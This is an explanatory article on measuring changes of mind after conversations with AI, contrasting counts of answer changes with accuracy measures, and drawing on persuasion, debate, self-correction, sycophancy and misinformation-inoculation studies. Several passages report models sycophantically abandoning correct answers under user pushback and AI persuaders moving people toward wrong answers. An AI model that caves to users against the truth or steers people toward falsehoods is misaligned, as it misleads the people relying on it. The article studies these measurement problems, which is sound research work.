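# Counting belief changes versus scoring whether they were improvements

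## Two ways to measure a change of mind

People change their minds after talking to AI systems, and AI systems change their answers when a user objects, another model criticises the answer, or someone asks them to reconsider. Researchers measure these changes in two ways. A count measure shows how often or how far beliefs moved, regardless of whether the beliefs were true. An accuracy measure shows whether beliefs were closer to the truth after the change than before.

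In a hypothetical study, 100 people answer a factual question, discuss it with a chatbot and answer again. Sixty are right at first. Twenty change their answer, 15 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, so 70 are right at the end. If instead 5 went from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, 50 would be right at the end. The chatbot changed one mind in five in both cases, but the conversation helped the group in the first and misled it in the second.

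In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge claims about COVID-19 true or false before and after hearing from AI advisers. In some sessions, two advisers debated. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one adviser argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, consultancy changed the answer in 38.3% of sessions and debate in 24.1%, so consultancy had the larger effect when measured by the number of changes. But accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate. Answers changed from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. That leaves changes from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions in each condition, so nearly all the additional changes under consultancy were from right to wrong.

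### What counts as a belief, and where it can go

A "belief" in these studies is a recorded response: a chosen answer, a rating from 0 to 100, or a probability. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a 0–100 scale for opinions on public policy, but in its finance task the "belief" was how a participant would split a sum of money between two invented funds. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model's belief as the probability the model states when asked, without assuming that the number matches anything inside the model. Some of these responses, such as the probability that a claim is true, can be compared with the truth, but a rating of 70 for agreement with a housing policy generally can't.

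When a study has an answer key (a record of the correct answers that does not depend on anyone in the study), each pair of first and final answers is one of five kinds of transition.

| First answer → final answer | Name | Is it an answer change? | Effect on the number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | Right answer kept | No | None |
| Right → wrong | Harmful change | Yes | One fewer |
| Wrong → right | Helpful change | Yes | One more |
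| Wrong → same wrong answer | Error kept | No | None |
| Wrong → different wrong answer | Error replaced | Yes | None |

Published studies often merge some of these rows. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models on revising their own answers and combined both kinds of lasting error into one category. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, separated wrong answers that became different wrong answers but grouped all unchanged answers together, right or wrong.

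Merging loses no information on a true-or-false question, where the last row is empty, but it can on arithmetic problems. When Zhang had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, revise its answers to 1,319 school maths problems, 425 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 708 were wrong both times. The merged category doesn't show how many of those 708 changed, so the share of answers that changed could be anywhere from 32% to 86%.

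### Count measures

The answer change rate is the share of all cases in which the final answer differs from the first. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a paper on models correcting their own reasoning, defines it formally as the average of a score that is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match.

The compliance rate is the share of cases in which the final answer is the one the persuader argued for, including cases where the person already held it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had persuaders try to sway people's answers on a quiz with two options per question. Compliance was 67.5% when the persuader was the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a human with money at stake. The baseline for these figures is about 50%, the rate expected if the persuader wrote nothing. This is because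 persuaders were assigned at random, with equal odds, to argue for the right option or the wrong one.

A mean shift is the average movement along a scale, usually after subtracting the movement in a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a UK policy stance, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Their control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. Relative to that group, elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. An average doesn't show how the movement was spread, because everyone shifting 8 points gives the same mean as a tenth of people shifting 80 and the rest not moving. Hackenburg and colleagues also report how many people switched sides, which is closer to the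 ordinary sense of changing one's mind. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Akbulut and colleagues report the odds of a flip relative to a control group that read static information cards. A person flips by crossing the midpoint of the scale to the side the model argued for. Suppose 20 people in 100 flip after talking to the model and 10 in 100 after reading the cards. The odds are 20 to 80 and 10 to 90, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Because only crossing the midpoint counts, a move from 49 to 51 is a flip but a move from 5 to 45 is not.

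### Accuracy measures

Net accuracy change is final accuracy minus starting accuracy (the share of answers that were right before the intervention), in percentage points. In the invented case, it is +10 in one version and −10 in the other. If people gave no answer before the intervention, a control group's accuracy can serve as the starting accuracy, as it did for Liu and colleagues. People who took their quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher when Claude argued for the right answers and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong ones.

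The net figure can hide many individual changes. In Zhang's study, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216, but it gained 27 right answers and lost 31. Two further rates measure these gains and losses separately. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) notes that other researchers call these the Error Correction Rate and the Error Introduction Rate.

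The denominators vary too, which is more likely to mislead. *Refining Over Resampling* divides the count of each kind of change by the total number of cases. Llama-3.1-8B made 44 harmful changes on the maths problems, which is 3.3% of all its answers but 19.1% of the ones it first got right.

The usual measure for stated probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to a claim scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Rahman and colleagues found an average score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which judges heard a single adviser, so the consultancy judges did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%.

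Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and how often their claims are true. About 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence should be true. A person can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. For example, if 60% of the claims in a set are true, someone who gives every claim 60% is perfectly calibrated.

### The kinds of study and their headlines

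In a persuasion experiment, a person or an AI system tries to move participants towards an assigned position. The main result is nearly always a count of how many changed their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers work up to October 2025, defines success as a measurable change in belief, attitude or intended behaviour. Under this definition, persuasion can succeed by talking someone into a conspiracy theory or out of one. Liu and colleagues are unusual in reporting both compliance and accuracy.

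In debate with a judge, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person or another model decides. Researchers study it mainly as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, so the main result is usually the judge's accuracy. One exception is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used subjective questions and acknowledges that this design rules out measuring whether the judge was right.

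Three kinds of study involve only models, at least in their usual form:

- In debate among models, several models, or several copies of one, answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own.
- In self-correction, a model reconsiders its own answer without any new information.
- In critique, the model itself or another one writes comments on an answer, and the model then answers again with the comments in view.

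The boundaries between the three are loose. Huang and colleagues, for example, ask a model for feedback on its own answer and call the whole procedure self-correction. Accuracy is usually the main result reported for all three, partly because most of the questions come from test sets with answer keys, and partly because a second pass that only produced different answers would not be useful.

Pushback studies are the least consistent. Pushback is a user's message disputing a model's answer, with or without evidence, and researchers use it to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. The model went from wrong to right in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%, so about three-quarters of the changes counted as sycophantic were corrections. *FIGS*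 (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) objects that labelling every answer change as sycophancy mixes justified updates with giving in. That objection is fair for *SycEval*'s headline figure but less fair for the study as a whole, which reports the two kinds of change separately.

Later work has mostly dropped the total. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) keeps only the right-to-wrong part of the SycEval test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) does much the same, using 1,000 exam questions that every model had answered correctly at first. Because the first answers were all correct, no change could be an improvement, and a model that never revises its answers gets a perfect score.

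### Why researchers count

Counting belief changes requires only two responses from the same person or model and a check on whether they differ. Scoring whether the changes were improvements also requires an answer key, which takes expert work and limits the questions a study can include. Rahman and colleagues started with a dataset whose labels experts had checked against scientific papers, then kept only the claims that were hard enough and unlikely to go out of date, which left 121.

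Many questions have no answer key. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a test called SYCON Bench for debates without a definitive correct answer, and it takes two counts from the test, the number of turns before a model first changes its stance and the number of times it changes under sustained pressure. Atwell and colleagues point out that measuring accuracy requires a ground truth, which subjective tasks lack. They also object to counting switches, because a user's opinion can be evidence and a switch may be a reasonable response to it.

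The best reason to count belief changes is that researchers sometimes want to measure influence itself. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, whoever influences more people wins elections and fundraising drives, and a campaign that can move opinion by an extra 4.6 points has an advantage whether or not its policy is good. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their reasoning, even if no bad outcome follows. A count is the right measure of whether a system can change people's minds, and an accuracy score could mislead. In the quiz, Claude had a large effect both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones, and pooling those questions would have cancelled out most of the effect. Counting becomes a problem when someone presents the count as evidence that people ended up better or worse informed.

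### The order of work

A careful evaluator first records each initial answer with its final answer, because accuracy totals from before and after don't show how many answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The evaluator then chooses a standard for improvement, preferably before anyone has seen the results. This is easy with an answer key. When nobody knows the answer, the evaluator has to decide what "better" could mean. One candidate is a warranted change, meaning one justified by the evidence received, whether or not the new belief proves true.

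The next step is to calculate the count and the accuracy measure from the same pairs. Starting accuracy belongs beside them, because the same recovery and harm rates can raise the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong and lower that of a model that is usually right. The last step is interpretation, which the earlier choices limit. Hackenburg and colleagues can say that AI systems moved opinion further than champion debaters did. But without a standard for what a sounder view would be, no reanalysis of their agreement ratings can show whether the people who moved now hold sounder views on UK policy.

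## Recording what someone believes before and after

Count measures and accuracy measures both start from a record of what a person or model answered before and after an intervention. Errors in that record affect every figure calculated from it, and most of these errors make beliefs look less stable than they are.

### A first answer or a control group

An evaluator can ask people for their answers both before and after the intervention, or ask only afterward and compare the answers with those of a control group. Only the first method shows who changed their answer, because a control group provides a baseline accuracy but not each person's earlier answer.

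Asking people what they believe beforehand may lead them to guess what the researcher is studying, or to stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Evidence from political surveys suggests that any resulting bias is small. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs across six studies and found that asking twice made estimates much more precise, with little or no bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw) repeated the comparison with 13,163 US adults and found that effects were consistently somewhat smaller when people had answered beforehand. A before-and-after design therefore probably understates persuasion a little, at least in surveys, though long conversations with a chatbot could differ.

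Asking people afterwards how much they changed is a poor shortcut. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often report their attitude instead of the change in it. For example, someone who supported a policy all along may answer that the new information made them more supportive. They suggest asking what the person would have thought without the information.

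When testing a model, an evaluator can easily get both a first answer and a control group, because a new conversation normally carries no memory of the last one.

### An answer, a rating or an action

A true-or-false answer records which side someone is on, and a rating also records how firmly. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then rate them again. The slider skipped 50, so everyone had to take a side. To analyse the ratings, subtract 50 from each, call the results *x*₁ (before) and *x*₂ (after), and let *a* be 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Then:

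- Belief switch = 1 if *x*₁ · *x*₂ < 0, and 0 otherwise.
- Belief shift = *a* · (*x*₂ − *x*₁).

A switch is a change of side, in either direction. A shift is the distance moved towards the AI's position, and it is negative if the person moved away. If the AI opposes a claim, someone who goes from 55 to 45 has switched and has a shift of 10, while someone who goes from 95 to 60 has a shift of 35 but hasn't switched.

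In Wu and colleagues' study, highly confident responses moved ratings further than tentative ones (13.2 points against 10.6), but they didn't make people significantly more likely to switch. A neutral tone increased both the shift, to 15.6 points, and the chance of a switch. If participants had only answered true or false, the researchers would have found no clear effect from a confident tone.

Accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The AI was always right about these claims, so agreeing with it meant being right. The rise doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the AI as readily if it had been wrong.

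A single answer also doesn't show how firmly a model holds a position. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, sampled 20 replies to each question in each condition. If a model gives way in 20% of its replies, a test that records only the most likely reply would miss this.

Another option is to measure the model's confidence, but there are several ways to do that. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, applied four of them to the same conversations:

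- Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked.
- Likelihood is how probable the model finds the words of its own answer.
- The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Tran trained it to predict whether first answers were right and then left it unchanged.
- P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

The table gives the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions. The model got 59.5% right before the user's second message.

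| User's second message | Final accuracy | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and offers the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell by about the same amount whether the objection lowered accuracy by 15 points or raised it by 25. P(True) fell only when the user offered a wrong answer. The probe wasn't a reliable guide to truth either, because its score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong after the user merely asked again. The exact pattern is specific to this model, but the measures gave conflicting results on the other models too. A claim that a model "became less confident" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which measure fell.

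Researchers can also record beliefs through actions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. Before and after the debate, they asked each model for its position and gave it a task in which its choice of software tool implied one. GPT-5 changed its stated position more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet (54.7% of cases against 24.9%), but the two models changed their behaviour at almost the same rate (40.6% and 40.0%).

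These totals don't show whether any change was an improvement, or whether a model's statements and actions changed on the same questions, which would require matching them case by case. Geng and colleagues also collected agreement ratings, with a result that resembles Wu and colleagues' finding about tone. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5, supplying information produced the most changes of side (72.7%), but appeals to values moved its ratings furthest, by 35.6 points compared with 29.4 for information.

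### When and where to ask again

Most studies measure belief only at the start and end. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a platform called PersuasionTrace that also records belief after every message from the persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued against whichever side they had started on, usually for four turns. A clustering method divided 84 participants into 44 who moved about 4 points on average and 40 who moved about 44. The second group moved mostly at the start and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average of about 23 points hides both the uneven movement and the drift. Because the method sorted people largely by how far they moved, the two groups are weak evidence for two distinct types of person.

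Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can themselves change behaviour, for example by encouraging people to settle on a number. Their control participants rated a claim while discussing something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, which shows how ratings move when nobody is arguing about the claim. Testing whether the extra questions weaken persuasion would require some participants to have the persuasive conversation with ratings only at the start and end. Because most of the claims were matters of opinion, the ratings can show that beliefs changed but not whether they improved.

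The timing of the final question matters for models too. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated positions changed early in a conversation, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after two rounds would have missed much of the change in behaviour.

An evaluator must also decide whether to ask again in the same conversation or in a new one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared models that were shown their first answer with models that weren't. Models that were shown it changed their answers less often, and their confidence rose by 0.21. Wu and colleagues also showed people their first rating, by marking it on the slider, which may have reduced the number of changes.

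Asking again in the same conversation is closer to what a user experiences, while asking in a new one removes the influence of the earlier answer. Either can work if the control uses the same method. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models and made a control by deleting only the user's line of pushback, so the first answer stayed in view in both versions. On moral questions, models in the control changed their answers far less often than they would have if answering afresh. A baseline taken from new conversations would therefore have overstated the background rate of change and understated the effect of pushback. Even with its first answer in view and no pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems.

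### False changes

Suppose 100 people answer a true-or-false question, talk to a chatbot about it and answer again, and 25 change their answer. In a control group of 100 who talk about something else, 10 change their answer. The chatbot raised the rate of change by 15 percentage points, and about 10 of the 25 changes would be expected without it.

The subtraction doesn't show which 10 of the 25 would have changed their minds anyway. It also gives only the minimum number of people the chatbot affected. If the chatbot kept all 10 people who would otherwise have changed their minds from doing so, and changed the minds of 25 others, it affected 35 people.

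In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) found similar proportions in a real system, a language model that answers questions using documents from a search index. They asked it each of 400 questions twice with a small index and twice with a larger one. Answers differed in 21.1% of comparisons between the two indexes and in 10.9% of comparisons between repeats on the same index, which leaves about 10 points associated with the larger index. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Subtracting the differences between repeats requires at least two answers per question in each condition, but most before-and-after studies collect one.

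Setting a model's temperature (the control for randomness in its replies) to zero doesn't remove this noise. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, found that doing the same computation at lower numerical precision changed about one in ten of their outcome labels. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the number of results that flipped between two runs varied by model, from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so one model's noise rate can't be used for another.

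The control condition determines what the subtraction removes. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, compared with 15–34% when the user asserted something false. But "Are you sure?" expresses doubt, so using it as the baseline would subtract part of the effect of being doubted. Google DeepMind's manipulation study used static information cards as the control, so its results show the effect of a conversation compared with reading rather than with no intervention.

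Wu and colleagues had no group that rated claims twice without seeing an AI response. They found that 19.3% of ratings moved away from the AI's position. Some of those people had misread the AI, and the share falls to 12.2% when scored against the position they thought it had taken. The rest may reflect distrust or random variation in the ratings. If random variation is equally likely in both directions, it also accounts for a similar number of the ratings that moved towards the AI.

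Random variation between repeated answers always adds to a count of belief changes, but it needn't bias the net change in accuracy. Two answers drawn from the same distribution are equally likely to be right, so repetition alone should produce as many helpful changes as harmful ones on average. However, many pushback tests keep only questions that the model got right at first, which makes every accidental change harmful.

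That is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual first result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A person whose ratings usually hover around 70 may happen to give 90 the first time and 72 the second. In PersuasionTrace the persuader would have argued against this person's side, so the drop would count as 18 points of persuasion. The control group lets Moore and colleagues allow for this, but Geng and colleagues' percentages are raw rates of change. Huang and Zhang saw the same thing in models. A model whose first answer was one it rarely gave tended to return to its usual answer almost regardless of what the user wrote.

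People may also change their answers because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to find. A control group doesn't remove this demand effect, because its members have no argument to go along with. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, cites reassuring evidence from Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who varied how much they told participants about a survey's purpose and found little difference in the results. It is less clear whether this holds when a chatbot openly argues for one side for ten minutes.

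Scoring free-text answers can record changes that never happened. Ning and Li found that 74.8% of repeated answers differed when a program compared their wording, but 10.9% differed when a model judged their meaning. Tran's program marked an answer right if it contained the correct one, so it would accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the answer was Hopper. When the user supplied the right answer, matching errors made up at least 80% of the apparent harmful changes in each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

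Using a model as the judge reduces some of these errors but adds others. Aamir and Bin Adil's judge agreed with a human on 162 of 200 conversations, and in 14 of the other 38 it marked a right answer wrong. Sometimes the model being tested withdraws its answer and no longer commits to any. Aamir and Bin Adil also found that counting these withdrawals as changes to a wrong answer can reverse a comparison between conditions.

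The format instruction that makes replies easy to score can affect the result. Gupta and colleagues moved it from the user's objection to the original question and changed its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, one model gave way to the objection 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The format instruction and any limit on reply length should therefore stay the same across conditions.

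### The minimum record

For each case, an evaluator should keep:

- the question, the participant or exact model version, the condition, and the full wording and settings used;
- the complete first and final replies, with the answer extracted from each and separate codes for withdrawn and unclear answers;
- any rating or probability, with the question that produced it and the turn at which it came;
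- the answer that the persuader or user argued for, if there was one;
- whether the first answer was visible at the time of the second;
- a link to control cases for the same question, including at least one plain repeat if the participant is a model;
- the correct answer, or an empty field for it.

Calculating the answer change rate requires only the two extracted answers. The compliance rate also requires knowing which answer was argued for, and every accuracy measure requires the correct answer. The correct answer can be added later, for instance when a forecast resolves, and anyone can rescore the saved replies with a better method.

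## Choosing the standard for a better belief

An evaluator who has saved each first and final answer still needs a standard to judge them by. The correct answers can come from calculation or measurement, from experts, from fact-checkers or from later events. The evaluator can instead judge whether each change was reasonable given the evidence. The choice matters because two standards can rank the same pair of interventions in opposite orders.

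### Where the correct answers come from

Questions settled by calculation or measurement have the most reliable answer keys. Anyone can recheck a sum or look up the height of a mountain, and the result doesn't depend on who is trying to persuade whom. But people seldom need persuading about sums, and success on them may not carry over to disputed questions. Models may also have memorised the answers to public test questions, so a model that returns to the right answer may just be recalling it.

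Expert consensus covers more questions, such as the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used. Laypeople who move towards the consensus usually move towards the truth, because experts have seen more of the evidence. But the consensus can be wrong, and on some questions experts barely agree. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had models judge submissions to an AI conference and used the conference's decisions as the correct answers. It cites an experiment at another conference in which two committees judged the same papers independently, and their decisions correlated at only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model's score might therefore depend on which committee's decisions it is compared with.

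Fact-checkers investigate claims that people meet online, often soon after the claims appear. However, they pick claims that look suspicious, so researchers usually have to get true items elsewhere. In a study of the game Go Viral!, the false posts came from fact-checking websites and the true ones from the Twitter accounts of reputable news outlets. Participants could partly tell such items apart by style. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers and found that people rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. People may be worse at recognizing false claims that no fact-checker has picked.

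Events settle some questions that no expert can answer in advance. He et al. used forecasting questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But evaluators have to wait for the outcomes, and a single outcome is a noisy measure of whether a forecast improved. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a conversation moves someone's forecast from 60% to 70%. If the event happens, their Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.09. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.49, although the new forecast was the better one. The average gain over many such questions is only 0.01, so an evaluator needs many questions to detect it.

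### Correct changes and warranted changes

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging an AI model's belief changes by whether the evidence warranted them. Judging the changes by an answer key the model can't see holds it responsible for information it didn't have.

Suppose a model says that a painting dates from 1650 and a user disputes the date. The museum's catalogue is normally reliable.

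| What the user offers | The new date is right | The new date is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from the catalogue | Warranted and correct | Warranted but incorrect, because the catalogue has a misprint |
| Insistence, with no reason given | Correct but unwarranted, because the user guessed well | Neither warranted nor correct |

An accuracy measure rewards the model for accepting a lucky guess and penalises it for trusting a misprinted catalogue, while a measure of warrant does the opposite.

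The two standards can therefore rank interventions differently. Suppose a model first gets 100 questions wrong. In one intervention, it reads a reference book that is right about 90 of them. In the other, a user insists on the correct answer to all 100 without giving any reasons. If the model accepts everything, it ends with 90 right answers after the book and 100 after the user. The user's insistence scores higher on accuracy, but the model would have given in just as readily to a user who was wrong.

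Accuracy is the right standard for finding out whether people or models ended up with more true beliefs in the cases tested. Warrant, meaning whether the argument justified the change, is more useful for predicting what will happen with other users and other questions. Its main weakness is that someone has to decide how much support is enough, and two careful evaluators can disagree about that, though they would rarely disagree about whether an answer matches the key.

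A test can limit that disagreement by setting how much support a suggested answer has. Shapira and colleagues kept the suggested answer the same and varied who endorsed it, or told the model what percentage of earlier questions the source had got right. Models followed a source more often as its stated record improved, which is what they should do. But they also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

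Which of two Claude models ranks higher can depend on the choice of test. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 would rank first on a test of resistance to users. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, so Sonnet 5 would rank first on a test of openness to good evidence. Opus 5 barely distinguished between the user and the source, while Sonnet 5 distinguished between them more but gave in to users far too often.

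Net accuracy would have been little help here. In half the cases the model was wrong at first and the suggestion was right, and in the other half the reverse was true. A model that accepted suggestions equally often in both halves would show no net change in accuracy, whether that rate was high or low. Shapira and colleagues also found that instructions against sycophancy reduced deference to reliable sources as well as to users. A test that contained only mistaken users would have scored this reduced deference as an improvement.

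### Why a test needs both true and false claims

Research on misinformation faced the problem of one-sided tests before research on AI persuasion did. In the browser game Bad News, players spread fake news to learn the techniques behind it. Its developers, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, compare this to inoculation, in which a weak dose of something harmful builds resistance. Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. But players may have become better at recognising false headlines or more suspicious of all headlines, and ratings of false headlines alone can't show which.

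Signal detection theory, a method that grew out of work on radar operators, separates the two. It starts with the share of true headlines that a person accepts (the hit rate) and the share of false headlines that they accept (the false alarm rate). Let *z* convert a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then:

- Discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). Higher values mean that the person separates true from false better.
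- Response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]. Higher values mean that the person is stricter about accepting anything.

The table gives invented results for two training courses.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
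| After a course that spreads doubt | 66% | 25% | 1.09 | 0.13 |

Both courses lower belief in false headlines, by 20 and 15 points, so both would look successful in a study that tested only false headlines. The second course also lowers belief in true headlines by 14 points and leaves discrimination unchanged. Response bias (*c*) rises in both cases, so a rise doesn't by itself show that a course failed.

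*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this kind of analysis to five published studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. Participants had rated items from 1 to 7, so the paper could use a measure of discrimination that makes fewer assumptions than *d*′. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper measured bias on a scale from −1 (accepting everything) to 1 (rejecting everything).

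In one study, 96 people who played Bad News went from 0.73 to 0.75 on discrimination, a difference that chance could easily explain, while their bias score rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another, discrimination stayed at 0.88 and bias rose from −0.16 to 0.14. Discrimination improved slightly in the largest sample, 13,564 players, from 0.88 to 0.91. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that the developers wrote the false items in that study themselves and took the true ones from heavily reported news. Many players would already have known the true items, which makes the small gain hard to interpret.

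In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams repeated an earlier study with 353 people, using more true tweets than the original. Half the participants played Bad News and half played Tetris. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, in line with the original finding, but belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51. Their ability to tell true tweets from false ones didn't change.

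The mix of true and false items can determine whether training appears to help. The study that Graham's teams repeated used 18 false tweets and 3 true ones. Suppose a course makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any claim, true or false. Their accuracy on those 21 tweets would rise by about 7 points. In a news feed where 95 of every 100 stories are true, it would fall by 9 points. Most people see far more true news than false, as Seabrooke and colleagues note, so the second figure is closer to the course's effect outside the laboratory.

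The inoculation researchers have replied with a larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the analysis but notes that all the experiments came from one extended research group. If their false items shared unrealistically clear warning signs, for example, pooling more experiments from the group wouldn't correct the problem. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments, instead found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more sceptical without improving discrimination.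 Paying people for correct answers did improve discrimination, and didn't make them more sceptical.

Seabrooke and colleagues re-examined one of the strongest results in the game's favour, from a study of 1,002 participants in India. Everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so an easier second set could have produced the improvement. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for about half of 150 new participants, discrimination went from 0.73 to 0.72. But the participants who saw the original order didn't improve either, so the order alone doesn't explain the earlier result. Each test had only two true headlines, so the scores depend heavily on which two the researchers chose.

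Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), whose team includes the game's developers, added exercises in which players learn whether their judgments were right. Their paper, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, reports better discernment, though Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible. So far, there is much stronger evidence that the games lower belief in false headlines than that they improve judgment.

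Balancing true and false items isn't always enough. If every false statement in a test opposes action on climate change, someone can score well by accepting whatever supports it. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* avoided this problem by including true and false statements both supporting and opposing action. One of its interventions made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delay, but had no comparable effect on the other three kinds of statement.

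Studies of AI need the same balance. The AI in Wu and colleagues' experiment was always right about the facts, so trusting it more could only help. In many pushback tests the user is always wrong, so trusting the user can only make the AI's answers worse. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by randomly assigning persuaders to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

### Tests that need no answer key

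Some tests of rationality need only a person's or model's own probabilities. One uses the martingale property, under which a rational agent's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after seeing new evidence.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a company will launch a product this year. A leak is 80% likely if the launch is coming and 30% likely if it isn't, so the overall chance of a leak is 60%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a leak should raise the forecast to 80% and the absence of one should lower it to 30%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as the current forecast. If the forecaster expected to end up at 65% on average, their forecast should already be 65%.

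Written for a belief *b*, the property is:

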